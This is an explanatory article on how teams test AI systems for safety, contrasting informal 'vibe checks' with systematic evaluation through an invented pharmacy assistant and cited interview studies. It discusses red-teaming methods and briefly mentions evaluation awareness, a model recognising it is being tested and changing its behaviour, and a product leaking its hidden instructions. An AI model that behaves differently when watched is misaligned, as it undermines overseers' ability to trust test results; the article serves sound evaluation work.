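# Testing the safety of AI systems: ad hoc probing and systematic evaluation

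## What it means to test an AI system for safety

Testing an AI system for safety means giving it inputs, observing what it writes or does, and checking the results against stated requirements. A requirement can be broad, such as a ban on instructions for building weapons, or narrow, such as a rule that no answer may suggest a dose above the maximum on a medicine's label. Most systems that companies test this way run on a large language model (LLM), a program that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece from the likely continuations of the text so far. These systems include chat assistants and agents, which also take actions such as issuing a refund.

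A failure is a system output or action that breaks a stated safety requirement. Harmful content is only one kind. In a pilot evaluation by NIST (2025), the US standards agency, an application broke its rules if it released prohibited information or withheld permitted information. A medical chatbot that refused every question would therefore fail this kind of test.

Teams differ widely in how carefully they look for failures. Ad hoc probing means trying inputs chosen on the spot and judging the outputs by eye, with no fixed plan, sample or record. Practitioners often call it a "vibe check". Systematic evaluation means testing with a stated sample of cases, a written standard of failure, a scoring method whose errors are known, and a record that lets others repeat the test. Much real testing falls between the two.

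### An invented pharmacy assistant

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chat assistant on its website. Customers ask about opening hours, side effects and how much of a medicine to take. In this illustrative example, the assistant handles 100,000 conversations a month, and 500 of them (0.5%) contain unsafe dosing advice. The chain's team does not know this. Because the true figure is fixed in advance, we can work out what the team would learn from each way of testing.

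That 0.5% is a failure rate, the share of outputs in a stated population of uses that are failures. The rate depends on the population as well as the number of failures. If 10,000 of the month's conversations concerned doses (again an illustrative figure), the same 500 failures would be a 5% failure rate among dosing conversations. Both rates would be correct, but a team that quoted either one without its population would mislead people.

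Real products make errors of this kind. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, 2026) reports that Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues found that OpenEvidence, a medical search tool for clinicians, gave incorrect dosing advice for a heart medication, including one dangerously high dose.

### Why one passed test says little

A language model offers much weaker guarantees under testing than a conventional program such as a tax calculator. A programmer tests the calculator by entering an income and comparing the result with the right answer. If nobody changes the code, the same income will normally give the same tax tomorrow, and the programmer can read the code to see which other incomes it handles the same way.

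An AI system's outputs can vary even when the prompt doesn't. The model usually picks each piece of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) surveys research in which answers differed even though the prompt, the model and the settings stayed the same. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, using every combination of four temperatures and five random starting points. Each answer was scored as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, the score changed at least once for 18 to 28% of the requests. Even at temperature zero, which removes the deliberate randomness, it changed for 5 to 12%, partly because of rounding in the hardware and partly because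 the scoring program was inconsistent.

A single change in 20 runs is a strict standard, and the answers look more consistent by another measure. For one of the models, a single answer matched the verdict from the pooled runs 92.5% of the time. Larsen tested only small models, so the exact figures may not apply to the large ones behind most commercial products.

Dosing advice can vary too. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) gave three written patient cases to six free chatbots between July and September 2025. Each of the six investigators also gave the cases to one chatbot three times, in a new browser session each time. The recommended daily dose differed between those runs by 0 to 1000%, so in the most extreme case the highest dose was eleven times the lowest. The study used only three cases, all hard ones involving critically ill patients with failing kidneys, and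 newer models have since replaced most of those tested. It is still good evidence that a chatbot that gives a tester a sensible dose may give the next user a different one.

The inputs are also open-ended. A customer can ask the pharmacy assistant about a child's fever medicine in a misspelt sentence, in another language, or five messages after mentioning a second drug that changes the answer. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises testers to vary the wording, include spelling errors and cover both novice and expert users. No list of test inputs will cover everything people type, and a pass on one phrasing is only partial evidence that the system will handle similar phrasings.

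Testers must also decide what counts as correct. In *Measurement is the key to helping keep AI on track*, Ray (2024) describes how Hanna Wallach, a researcher at Microsoft, moved from questions such as whether a model had correctly picked out the cats in an image to measuring what she calls "fuzzy human concepts" such as fairness.

Experts can disagree even about drug dosing, which is stated in numbers. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT in delivering patient instructions for medications*, four experts read the same instructions for tirzepatide, a diabetes drug, and apixaban, a blood thinner. Three judged them factually correct, but the fourth found wrong dosing frequencies in some versions. Hambrick and colleagues add that specialists often recommend a range of doses where no single answer is right. Sometimes the people scoring cannot decide at all. When NIST had annotators judge whether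 an application had broken its rules, they chose "unable to determine" in 111 of 741 answers.

### The model and the system around it

Customers of the pharmacy chain never meet the language model on its own. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) calls the model the "core engine" and the system the complete product around it. For the pharmacy assistant, that product would include:

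- **Instructions**, which the developers write and the model receives before every conversation. Developers call them the system prompt.
- **Retrieval**, a search step that fetches passages from the chain's medicine leaflets and adds them to the model's input.
- **Filters**, which screen the customer's message or the draft answer and block some of them.
- **Tools**, such as a function that looks up a customer's prescription.

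Any of these can cause a failure or prevent one. If the search step fetches the adult leaflet for a question about a child, the model may copy the adult dose correctly and still give dangerous advice. A test of the model alone would miss this. Conversely, a filter might stop a bad answer that the same test would count as a failure. The Singapore institute therefore warns that a strong score on a public leaderboard does not show that a system built on the model is fit for use.

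*Protocol-constrained AI enhances tacrolimus dosing accuracy in kidney transplant care* shows how much the surrounding parts matter. The study tested an assistant that recommends doses of an anti-rejection drug. The researchers rewrote its instructions, telling it more strictly to follow the hospital protocol and to verify the current dose first. In simulated cases, its adherence to the protocol rose from 73% to nearly 92%. It also became more consistent, giving identical outputs in 183 of 211 repeated cases, up from 163. But rounding discrepancies became more common, which is a reason to retest the whole system even after a change meant to improve it. Microsoft's *What is AI red teaming?* also advises retesting after any edit to the system prompt, because nobody can predict the effects without testing.

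Testing the parts separately is still useful. IMDA points out that an application can retrieve irrelevant documents and still give the right answer, so testing only the final output can miss a fault in the search step. Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* recommends testing both the base model and the application, and preferably testing the application through the interface that customers use.

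### Finding failures and measuring how often they occur

Testing an AI system for safety involves finding out what kinds of failure it is capable of and measuring how often they occur. People easily confuse these two tasks.

Red teaming, an organised attempt by people or programs to make a system fail, mostly serves to find failures. NIST reserves the term for adversarial prompting and stress testing by people, while IMDA also includes harmless or confusing questions that ordinary users might ask. Under either definition, the result is a collection of examples. A tester at the pharmacy chain who poses as a nurse and gets the assistant to double a child's dose has found a failure that the chain needs to fix, but has not learned whether it happens to five customers a month or five thousand. In its planning guide, Microsoft asks teams to explain this limitation in their reports, so that nobody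 takes a few striking examples as a measure of how widespread a harm is.

Measurement takes more steps. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing generative AI, starts with written scoring instructions that define what counts as a violation. The next step is to create test cases, each of which is one input, with its context, on which the system's behaviour is scored. The auditors run the cases, a judge labels each transcript, and a rate is calculated from the labels. The method's worked example combines six forbidden behaviours with four conditions of interaction, and uses five scenarios for each of the 24 combinations, for a total of 120 test cases.

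The failure rate from such a set describes those 120 cases, not the share of real conversations that go wrong, because real users are not spread evenly over the 24 combinations. The design ensures that each forbidden behaviour is tested, even if customers seldom provoke it.

The two jobs depend on each other. A measured rate covers only the kinds of failure described in the scoring instructions, and someone has to discover those failures first. Microsoft's planning guide therefore puts a round of manual red teaming before systematic measurement. Ray describes a similar division of labour inside the company, where a red team and customer feedback reveal problems, and Wallach's group defines and measures them, then measures again after other teams have built a fix.

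### Four choices that decide how rigorous a test is

The rigour of a test depends on how the team selects cases, how many it runs, who or what judges the outputs, and whether the team records its plan and results.

Test cases can come from a tester's imagination, a designed set, or live data, meaning conversations or actions from real use of the deployed system. To make a claim about a whole population of uses, a team needs a representative sample, meaning cases drawn at random from that population. The choice of cases can change a product's results. NIST's pilot used annotators' answers about broken rules to help calculate a score out of 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. A meal-planning application scored 5.33 on prompts written in advance and 2.50 when people used it in realistic settings, while a travel application's score rose from 3.00 to 3.42. The pilot was small, but testing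 with only the written prompts would have made the meal planner look riskier than it did in realistic use. Invented cases also carry the risk of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behavior.

The number of cases limits how rare a failure the team can expect to see. IMDA separates breadth, the range of topics and types of user, from depth, which includes repeating the same case and trying slight variations of it. A team could collect a thousand answers by asking a thousand different questions once each, which favours breadth, or by asking ten questions a hundred times each, which favours depth.

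The basic unit of judging is the human label, a person's verdict on one output under a written standard. Human labeling is slow, so teams also use automated metrics, which are scores computed without a person reading the output. A simple metric checks whether an answer contains a required phrase. A more flexible option is an LLM judge, a language model instructed to decide whether another system's output is a failure. LLM judges make mistakes, and to measure them a team needs a calibration set, a set of outputs that both people and the judge have scored.

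Three measures describe those mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of true failures that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. A judge that flagged every pharmacy conversation would have perfect sensitivity and zero specificity. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are true failures, so the lower it is, the more of their time the pharmacists reading the flags spend on false alarms.

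IMDA recommends setting the pass mark before a test so that nobody moves it after seeing the results. Microsoft's planning guide recommends that testers record the date, the input, the output and, where available, an identifier for reproducing the case during red teaming. Without these records, a team cannot rerun a failed case to check whether a fix has worked.

The table compares four common levels of testing on these choices. The case counts are rough orders of magnitude.

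| Level of testing | How the team selects cases | How many | Who or what judges | What the team records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few improvised prompts | The tester thinks of them on the spot | Up to a few dozen | The tester, by eye | Little or nothing |
| A scripted set read by hand | The team writes them in advance from expected uses and known risks | Tens to a few hundred | People who read every answer | Prompts, answers and verdicts |
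| A fixed set scored automatically | The team writes or generates them once and reuses them for each version | A hundred to many thousands | A rule or an LLM judge | Cases, scoring instructions and scores for each version |
| Sampled live data scored automatically and checked by people | A random draw from real conversations | Hundreds to many thousands | An LLM judge, with human labels on a subset | Sampling plan, judge version, human labels and the judge's measured errors |

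Actual tests often fit more than one row, because a team can be strict on one choice and lax on another. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed a designer of a creative writing assistant who ran the same kind of prompt for many characters and recorded marks out of ten in a very large spreadsheet. The designer selected prompts and kept records in an orderly way, but based each mark on whether a line felt right for the character. The kidney study by Hambrick and colleagues had fixed cases, expert judges and a definition of agreement set beforehand, but only three patients. Larsen collected 70,080 answers, but the requests all came from two public collections of harmful prompts, which may not resemble what users of a particular product ask.

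The pharmacy chain could make a similar mistake on a larger scale by running an LLM judge over all 100,000 conversations in a month without comparing its verdicts with human labels. If the judge flagged, say, 2,000 conversations, the team could not tell how many of the 500 unsafe ones were among them.

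## How product teams test in practice

Most of what researchers know about safety testing inside companies comes from asking the people who do it, in interviews, surveys and written reports. The researchers did not check these accounts against the products or count the failures that testing missed, so their work can show which methods are common but not how well they work.

### The mix of methods

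In the broadest study, van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025. The interviewees' products included a system that writes up clinical conversations, a legal research tool and voice assistants for cars. Some worked in firms of fewer than five people, others in companies with more than 500. Most built on models that other companies had trained.

| Practice | Interviewees who described it (of 19) | What it included |
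|---|---|---|
| User feedback | 17 | Thumbs-up buttons, watching people use the product, interviews |
| Expert review | 15 | Lawyers checking legal accuracy, red teaming sessions |
| Automated tests | 13 | Standard accuracy scores, public rankings of models, LLM judges |
| Vibe checks | 12 | Trying prompts and judging the answers by feel |

These numbers count people who mentioned a practice, regardless of how often or carefully they did it. The automated category is especially broad, since it includes looking up a public ranking before choosing a model. Only three of the 19 used an LLM judge, for instance to check whether a chatbot's answers were based on the documents it had retrieved. Another interviewee considered using one but rejected it as an untraceable "black box".

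User feedback was the most common practice, but six interviewees doubted the value of simple signals such as a thumbs-up. One worked on legal research, where an answer can go wrong in several ways and the team cannot tell from a thumbs-down which one occurred. User feedback can also miss safety problems, because a pharmacy customer who gets a clear, friendly answer with too high a dose in it has no reason to complain. Users and developers may also disagree about whether a response is wrong. An interviewee who worked on voice controls for cars described people who were delighted by a response that the engineers considered a bug.

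Expert review was sometimes two or three colleagues examining the product together. A retail company took a more organised approach. It interviewed interior designers, held workshops with them, and then had them score the accuracy of its system's outputs on a platform that an intern had built.

One interviewee, who worked on governance at a large software company, said that some teams "launch without evaluating". She is the only source for this claim. Such teams could be more common than the interviews suggest, because the researchers recruited through professional networks, social media and conferences, and people who have given up on evaluation are less likely to volunteer to talk about it.

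### From gut feeling to written tests

Few of the people who relied on vibe checks could explain clearly what they did. The designer of the creative writing assistant, with her spreadsheet of marks, was an exception. She asked herself whether each line would sound like a real person if she read it aloud. Her method sits between ad hoc probing and systematic evaluation. Someone else could rerun the prompts in her spreadsheet but could not reproduce her marks, because they depended on her own judgment of what sounded real.

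Other interviewees used informal checks as a first step towards stricter evaluation. A data scientist who worked on law enforcement tools began by typing prompts to learn what he should look for in the answers. He then generated a larger batch of answers with different models, prompts and settings, and gave them to users in a spreadsheet to rate. A researcher at an education company kept a list of qualities he noticed he liked or disliked in outputs. He gave the list to a language model as criteria for reviewing new outputs, but made the final decisions himself.

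Eleven of the 19 said they had tried to turn their habits into reusable tests, and most of those eleven said they had not got as far as they wanted. Six kept records of their methods for later projects.

Software engineers have names for some of the stages in between. Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Untestable*, sorted manual testing into three kinds:

- **Exploratory testing** has a goal, such as finding out how the system handles unusual requests, but the tester chooses each input after seeing the last answer.
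- **Ad hoc testing** has no goal set in advance and usually leaves no record.
- **Scripted testing** follows test cases that the team wrote beforehand, sometimes with each case tied to a requirement.

Exploratory testing was the most common kind in their data, followed by ad hoc testing. A smaller group used scripts. Some teams also wrote automated tests, mainly for the ordinary code around the model. In the pharmacy assistant, such a test could confirm that every answer about a dose contains a number and a unit, but it would pass both "500 mg" and "5,000 mg" because it doesn't check whether the dose is correct.

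However, the participants were undergraduates. The data came from 99 individual reports on 21 team projects in one third-year course, which had taught them these testing techniques. The reports also counted toward their grades, so the students had a reason to make their testing sound orderly. The terms are useful, but the study is weak evidence of how often professionals use each kind of testing.

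### Published benchmarks and home-made tests

A benchmark is a fixed, usually public set of test prompts with a scoring method for comparing models. Few product teams seem to rely on safety benchmarks, although they are an obvious place to start.

For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks, four of whom worked in industry at the time. The interviews took place between November 2025 and January 2026. Even these developers did not use published benchmarks to evaluate deployed systems. Those with industry experience said they relied on red teaming, logs of user activity, and user feedback.

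They doubted benchmarks for several reasons. One developer pointed out that a company faces no particular consequences when its product scores badly. He also thought that a prompt stays valid only until its author shares it, because AI companies then collect it as training data and new models learn to handle it. He therefore updates his benchmarks regularly and gives each one an expected expiry date. The other four developers had not updated theirs since publication. One of them had put his benchmark on a public site and presented it at a conference, but never found out whether anyone used it.

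Five people, mostly from the researchers' own professional network, cannot represent an industry, but their account agrees with what van der Maden and colleagues heard from a different group of 19 interviewees. None of the 19 ran a comprehensive benchmark suite on a product, and one called such suites "bordering on useless" for their purposes, though several consulted public rankings to shortlist models.

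General benchmarks and collections of red teaming prompts seldom contain the questions a particular product will face. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse such collections. Twenty saw red teaming as a search through possible prompts for ones that make a model misbehave, and nineteen worked only with single messages rather than longer conversations. If the pharmacy team borrowed a collection of that kind, it would learn little about how its product responds to a customer who mentions a second drug and asks about the dose five messages later.

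That study mainly describes academic work. Fifteen of the interviewees were PhD students, and only three of the 16 invited industry practitioners agreed to take part.

Tests that product teams write themselves fit the product better, but outsiders rarely see them. Li and colleagues ask companies to publish at least a general description of how they evaluate safety, so that others can judge or improve their methods.

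### Automation at a large company

*Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024) is an older study of testing at Microsoft, a company with far more resources. Nahar and colleagues interviewed 26 people who were adding language models to Microsoft products, then emailed a survey to 12,878 employees. Of the 332 who responded, 182 went on to the part about language models.

Even there, much of the work was manual. Among the survey respondents, 76.6% reported manual effort in testing, 46.5% said their team chose its metrics ad hoc, and 36.3% said their team's evaluation was lacking or inconsistent. Only 29.6% had tried running automated evaluations on a schedule. Van der Maden and colleagues misreport two of these figures, writing that teams spend 76.6% of their effort on manual testing and that only 36.3% have proper evaluation mechanisms. The first figure is a share of respondents,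 and the second is the share who reported a problem with evaluation.

LLM judges were already common at Microsoft. Nine of the 12 product teams interviewed used them for at least one feature. About half of the survey respondents had tried them, and nearly all of those found them at least somewhat useful. In the 2025 study, three of the 19 interviewees used them, but the difference doesn't show a decline. Microsoft had built its own tools for the purpose, whereas the later study looked for people without that kind of support. The Microsoft figure also counts teams rather than individuals.

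Teams that had the tools still had to work out how to use them. Some interviewees called the automated judges "flaky" for giving inconsistent verdicts on similar answers, and teams had people review the judges' initial verdicts. Other teams used a judge where an exact test would have worked better, such as when checking whether generated code followed the rules of its programming language.

Ten of the 26 interviewees brought up bugs that had reached users, and one recalled a feature printing its own hidden instructions. The researchers did not record how each team had tested beforehand, so the number can't be used to compare testing methods. Every team they interviewed released new features to a small group first and widened access in stages, which limits the damage from bugs that tests miss.

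The survey covers one company, fewer than 3% of the people contacted replied, and the products date from 2024 or earlier. Its percentages are best read as a record of one large firm's early experience.

### How organisations narrow red teaming

Several of these studies mention companies relying on red teaming, but it is hard to tell from the term alone how freely the testers can work. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. The interviewees included company employees, outside contractors, university researchers and a product manager, and more than half had less than a year's experience.

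Some testers could look only for failures that somebody else had listed. One worked on a system that writes comments under social media posts. Each of the four members of his team watched for a different set of keywords, and their discussions did not go beyond those words. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. A word list may work for a ban on particular expressions, but it would be almost useless for the pharmacy assistant, because advice to take ten tablets instead of one contains no forbidden word.

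Late timing also limited the work. Eleven interviewees said red teaming began after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes came just before release. By then, a serious finding means expensive changes and perhaps a missed launch. One tester recalled his boss hinting, on the fifth day of an exercise, that the red team should let the defenders (the blue team) win. When another tester's team found a way to pause the sensors that supplied data to a weather prediction system, their managers were furious and ordered them to stop the attacks.

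Red teams were often junior and outnumbered. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the blue team. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Testers who work closely with the developers can also lose some independence. One interviewee said that people who know how a model was trained tend to look for faults along the same lines, and so become less inventive.

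Some companies aimed only to meet the minimum that regulation required. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the second-least compliant firm in its industry, reasoning that regulators would go after the worst one.

Some accounts were more encouraging. A company testing an AI therapy product arranged for a counsellor to follow up when a test user showed signs of distress. A product manager in school education wanted his team to look for misleading content as well as plainly harmful material.

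The keyword lists probably stem largely from Chinese rules on online content, so that finding may not apply in other countries. The pressure to avoid finding problems late, when they are expensive to fix, is easier to generalise. One practitioner told van der Maden and colleagues about coworkers who heard about a problem late in development and decided to release the product anyway.

### Outside testers on live products

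Singapore has tried another arrangement, with specialist firms testing products already in use. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot that matched 17 organisations with 16 testing firms. The foundation ran it with IMDA, the government agency behind the starter kit, between February and May 2025. The products included a summariser of medical reports, an assistant for staff investigating money laundering, and a public chatbot about road safety.

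Sixteen of the 17 products were live, although seven of those were in beta or open only to a limited group. Most served specialist staff, and only five dealt directly with customers or citizens. In 12 cases, a person was part of the workflow and might catch a bad output before it did harm. The pharmacy assistant, which answers customers with nobody in between, would have been one of the riskier products.

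The testers rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check public-facing products for harmful content. They mostly built test sets for the particular use, and many added red teaming or simulated users to cover unusual situations. They most often scored the answers using human review and LLM judges. Many participants warned that LLM judges needed careful design and calibration against human verdicts.

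The fit of the test cases and the use of LLM judges put this pilot closer to systematic evaluation than most of the testing described in the interviews. However, the participants were not typical, because they had volunteered for outside scrutiny and each worked with at least one firm whose business is testing AI products.

An ongoing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, followed on 7 July 2025. According to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that tracks AI policy, its aims include informing future testing standards and helping the market for AI testing grow. AI Verify Foundation expects participants to publish limited details of each exercise but not the test results, so outsiders can't see how often a product failed.

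### Why testing stays informal

Careful testing takes a lot of experts' time. Suppose a pharmacist needs two minutes to read and judge each of the assistant's conversations. Reading 1,000 random conversations would take about 33 hours and turn up about five unsafe ones at the assumed rate of 0.5%. Typing in 20 questions and reading the answers takes less than an hour. Three of the practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed said specialist reviewers were expensive to recruit, and one added that testers inside his own company found the work boring. New evaluation software does not always save time, because someone has to learn to use it.

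Privacy rules can make testing harder. At Microsoft, Nahar and colleagues found that developers often could not read commercial customers' prompts or the model's replies. Teams without this access have to invent test cases even though thousands of real ones exist. A language model can write them quickly, but 42.1% of the survey respondents reported heavy dependence on such synthetic data as a problem.

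Teams also struggle to decide what to measure, a problem that money alone would not solve. Of the 19 practitioners in the 2025 interviews, 13 struggled to define a good output and 13 struggled to choose a method. One practitioner's team chose "groundedness", meaning whether an answer rests on the documents the system retrieved, because her colleagues objected to it least. An answer can score well on this measure and still be wrong, for example if the assistant accurately copies a dose from the wrong leaflet.

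Another interviewee, a data scientist in content moderation, chose a measure called the F1 score because it gave her colleagues a single number. F1 combines precision and sensitivity as follows:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

However, filters with the same F1 score can let through very different amounts of dangerous advice. Suppose two filters screen the pharmacy's conversations, 500 of which are unsafe (the figures are again illustrative). The first flags 250 conversations, all of them unsafe, and misses the other 250 unsafe ones. The second flags all 500 unsafe conversations, along with 500 safe ones. Both have an F1 score of about 0.67.

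Some guidance has appeared since those interviews. IMDA drew on the Singapore pilot for its starter kit, which it published in January 2026 after consulting more than 60 companies, but the kit is voluntary. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) lists a new accreditation programme for AI testers among that year's announcements. It is not yet clear whether either has changed what ordinary teams do.

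People with the right skills are also scarce. Conventional software engineers learn to expect every test to pass, and a data scientist at Microsoft described having to explain that 63 failures on a set of test cases could be acceptable because they show the system's limits. An engineer on a team without a data scientist said nobody there could explain what was going wrong. Subject experts know things that engineers don't, but they often know little about AI. In Li and colleagues' interviews, a benchmark developer said that even psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm. Participants in the Singapore pilot suggested next steps, and the themes in AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* included more training and more chances for testers and product teams to share experience.

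A lack of resources is not the only reason teams test informally. A software engineer in the 2025 interviews argued that effort should be proportional to the stakes, so a tool that suggests team names does not need a pharmacist's review. Van der Maden and colleagues go further and suggest that informal judgement may be a necessary response to how language models behave. Seventeen of their 19 interviewees also had trouble turning results into improvements, which makes more measurement harder to justify.

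Deadlines also affect when teams test. A designer of voice systems for vehicles explained that an early project has to win funding inside the company, so teams put off user studies until the studies can help its case. By the time the money arrives, the product may be nearly finished. An engineer who worked on the clinical documentation system recommended building the evaluation tools before the features they will test, so the team can use them throughout development. He also said his own company had not yet formalised its evaluation.

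## Probing by hand: what it finds and what it can prove

Probing by hand takes fewer resources than any other way to test an AI system, and planning makes it much better at finding failures. But it is poor evidence that failures are absent or rare, however carefully the testers work.

Microsoft and OpenAI have described their methods at length. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which had tested over 100 products by October 2024. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains how OpenAI recruits outside experts to look for problems in its models.

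### How to probe well

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from possible harms, whereas a tester who improvises will probably ask the pharmacy assistant about adult doses of common painkillers, in tidy English. The testing team lists what could go wrong in the real world, then works backwards to the ways a person could cause it. The list depends on what the system can do and where people use it. For example, the same model's mistakes would matter far more when it summarises patient records in a hospital than when it helps a novelist.

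One data scientist whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed borrows a method from safety engineering called system-theoretic process analysis. He writes down what he doesn't want to happen, derives hazards from that, and turns the hazards into requirements for the product. Every test is tied to a requirement, so when a test fails, he knows which requirement the product has broken. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, recommend discussing what a system must never do before anyone builds it. They find that asking people this question often brings out unstated assumptions.

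The next step is to decide who might be asking and how. Ahmad and colleagues attach questions to each area of testing: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For the pharmacy assistant, part of an illustrative plan could look like this:

| What must not happen | Who is asking | Ways to vary the question |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives an adult dose for a child | A tired parent | State the child's age, the weight or neither; write in Spanish; mention the child only in the fourth message |
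| It overlooks a dangerous combination of medicines | An older customer with several prescriptions | Use brand names; misspell one; name the second medicine long before asking about the dose |
| It tells someone who has taken too much to wait and see | A frightened customer | Give the exact amount, a vague amount, or only a hint that something is wrong |
| It withholds a dose printed on the leaflet | A carer with a routine question | Ask in five words; ask in a long message full of irrelevant detail |

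Microsoft's team plays both attackers and ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user encounters it than when someone has worked to extract it, yet most safety research assumes an attacker. In one operation, the testers held long conversations with a chatbot while posing as people in distress, including one who had lost a loved one and one who talked about self-harm.

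Testers should also check how a model behaves in different languages. Microsoft's team tested the Phi-3.5 family of models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The developers had done the final stage of training, which includes safety training, only in English, but the models' refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. All four languages have plenty of online text to learn from. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that languages with less text need further study, so a pharmacy with many Somali-speaking customers can't rely on this result.

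When an answer looks odd, the tester should leave the plan and follow it up. Sending the same prompt in a fresh session shows whether the problem comes back. Changing one detail at a time, such as the child's age or an earlier message, helps show what the problem depends on. Microsoft's team did this thoroughly when it tested an image generator for gender stereotypes. The testers wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their gender. One picture of a male boss would have been almost no evidence of a stereotype, but they sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand.

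Someone who knows the subject has to read the answers. An engineer may find an answer clear and helpful but miss something a pharmacist might notice, such as a dose that would harm a patient with weak kidneys. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a language model could judge simple matters, such as whether an answer contained hate speech, but was less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine. They turned to experts for content that neither they nor a model could assess.

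The choice of experts depends on the product. For GPT-4, a language model, OpenAI prioritized experts in fields such as the natural sciences and cybersecurity. For DALL-E 3, which makes images, it looked more for people with experience of misinformation and bias in pictures.

The team also has to choose which version to test. Ahmad and colleagues point out that testing an early model without safeguards can show developers what it is capable of, but the results may be out of date by the time the finished product is released. This gives the pharmacy team another reason to concentrate on the complete assistant.

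The tester should log every input and output. OpenAI asks its testers to record the prompt and the answer, the kind of problem, how serious it is on a fixed scale, and why they chose that rating. If testers save only the failures, nobody can tell later whether five bad answers came from 20 attempts or 500. The team can also use a full log to build a fixed test set.

Probing by hand can find behavior that no existing rule covers and that a test written from a list of known harms might miss. While testing GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, OpenAI's outside testers noticed that it sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice. The company decided that the model should use only its preset voices, then built safeguards and an automated test to detect when it departed from them.

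### What a failure proves, and what a clean session doesn't

One confirmed failure proves that a system can fail in that way. If a pharmacist checks the log and agrees that the assistant recommended twice the safe dose for a child, no number of good answers can show that the assistant is incapable of that mistake. The answer is dangerous even if only one customer in 20 receives it.

Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if a testing procedure would produce a false alarm one time in 100, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the system has the fault by about 100.

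A session that finds no failures is much weaker evidence. It can't prove that a failure is absent, because the next question might trigger it. It also can't prove that the failure rate is low, which is easier to overlook. Suppose, for illustration, that all 500 of the assistant's unsafe conversations each month are among 2,000 about children's medicines. A tester who asks only about adults will find no failures, even after 4,000 questions. A colleague who asks only about children may get unsafe answers about a quarter of the time, although the rate across all conversations is 0.5%. Both testers chose their own cases, so neither has measured how often customers receive unsafe advice.

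Kaur gives a general mathematical argument that zero failures in a test put no upper limit on the failure rate in use, unless the team can justify an assumption that connects the two. All the harm could come from kinds of prompts that the test barely covers but real users send constantly.

That assumption is often doubtful. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 messages that real people had sent to chatbots. On a measure of similarity based on shared words, the collections' prompts scored 0.18 against one another and 0.057 against the real messages. The real messages came from ordinary use, and the collections may look more like genuine attacks. If the tester had drawn the 40 questions at random from real conversations, she could have calculated an upper limit, which depends on the number of cases.

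A session can also contain less evidence than its number of prompts suggests. A skilled tester bases each question on the last answer. Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 probes this way has run one trial, because the probes aren't independent. A second trial would require a different tester to start again without seeing the first one's notes.

Percentages from such sessions are just as hard to interpret. The attack success rate is the share of attempts to provoke bad behaviour that succeed. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that people often compare rates that measure different things. For example, one team may count a harmful request as a success if any of several attempts gets an answer, while another counts only the first attempt.

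The pharmacy team could make a similar mistake. Suppose its testers get eight unsafe answers from 40 prompts in March and three from 40 new prompts in May. The assistant may have improved, or the May questions may have been easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists other things that can change a red team's results, including who is on the team, what instructions they receive and how many rounds they run.

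A clean session, one in which testers find no harm, can still be evidence of safety if the testers are good at finding the fault they are looking for. Kaur gives an invented example in which a team finds harm in 90% of its sessions with a dangerous system and 10% of its sessions with an acceptable one. A clean session is then nine times as likely with the acceptable system, so it divides the odds that the system is dangerous by nine. If the team instead finds harm in 85% of its sessions with acceptable systems, a clean session lowers those odds by only a third.

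To estimate the first of those percentages, a team needs a system it knows is faulty. The pharmacy could put a wrong children's leaflet into a private copy of the assistant and see how many testers notice. Kaur says AI laboratories routinely build reference models of this kind, but almost none report how often their testing catches the problem. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how strong a clean result is as evidence of safety.

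### The case for informal checks

Some practitioners would object that all this asks too much of an informal check. One engineer told van der Maden and colleagues that vibe checks were "irreplaceable" as a first line of evaluation. The researchers largely agree and give several reasons for calling such checks necessary.

When a team uses a general-purpose model for a particular job, there may be no ready-made test for that job. Users can reasonably disagree about what a good answer is. A low score rarely shows whether the fault lies in the instructions, the search step or the model. A person who reads the answer can notice a problem that nobody thought to measure and describe what is wrong.

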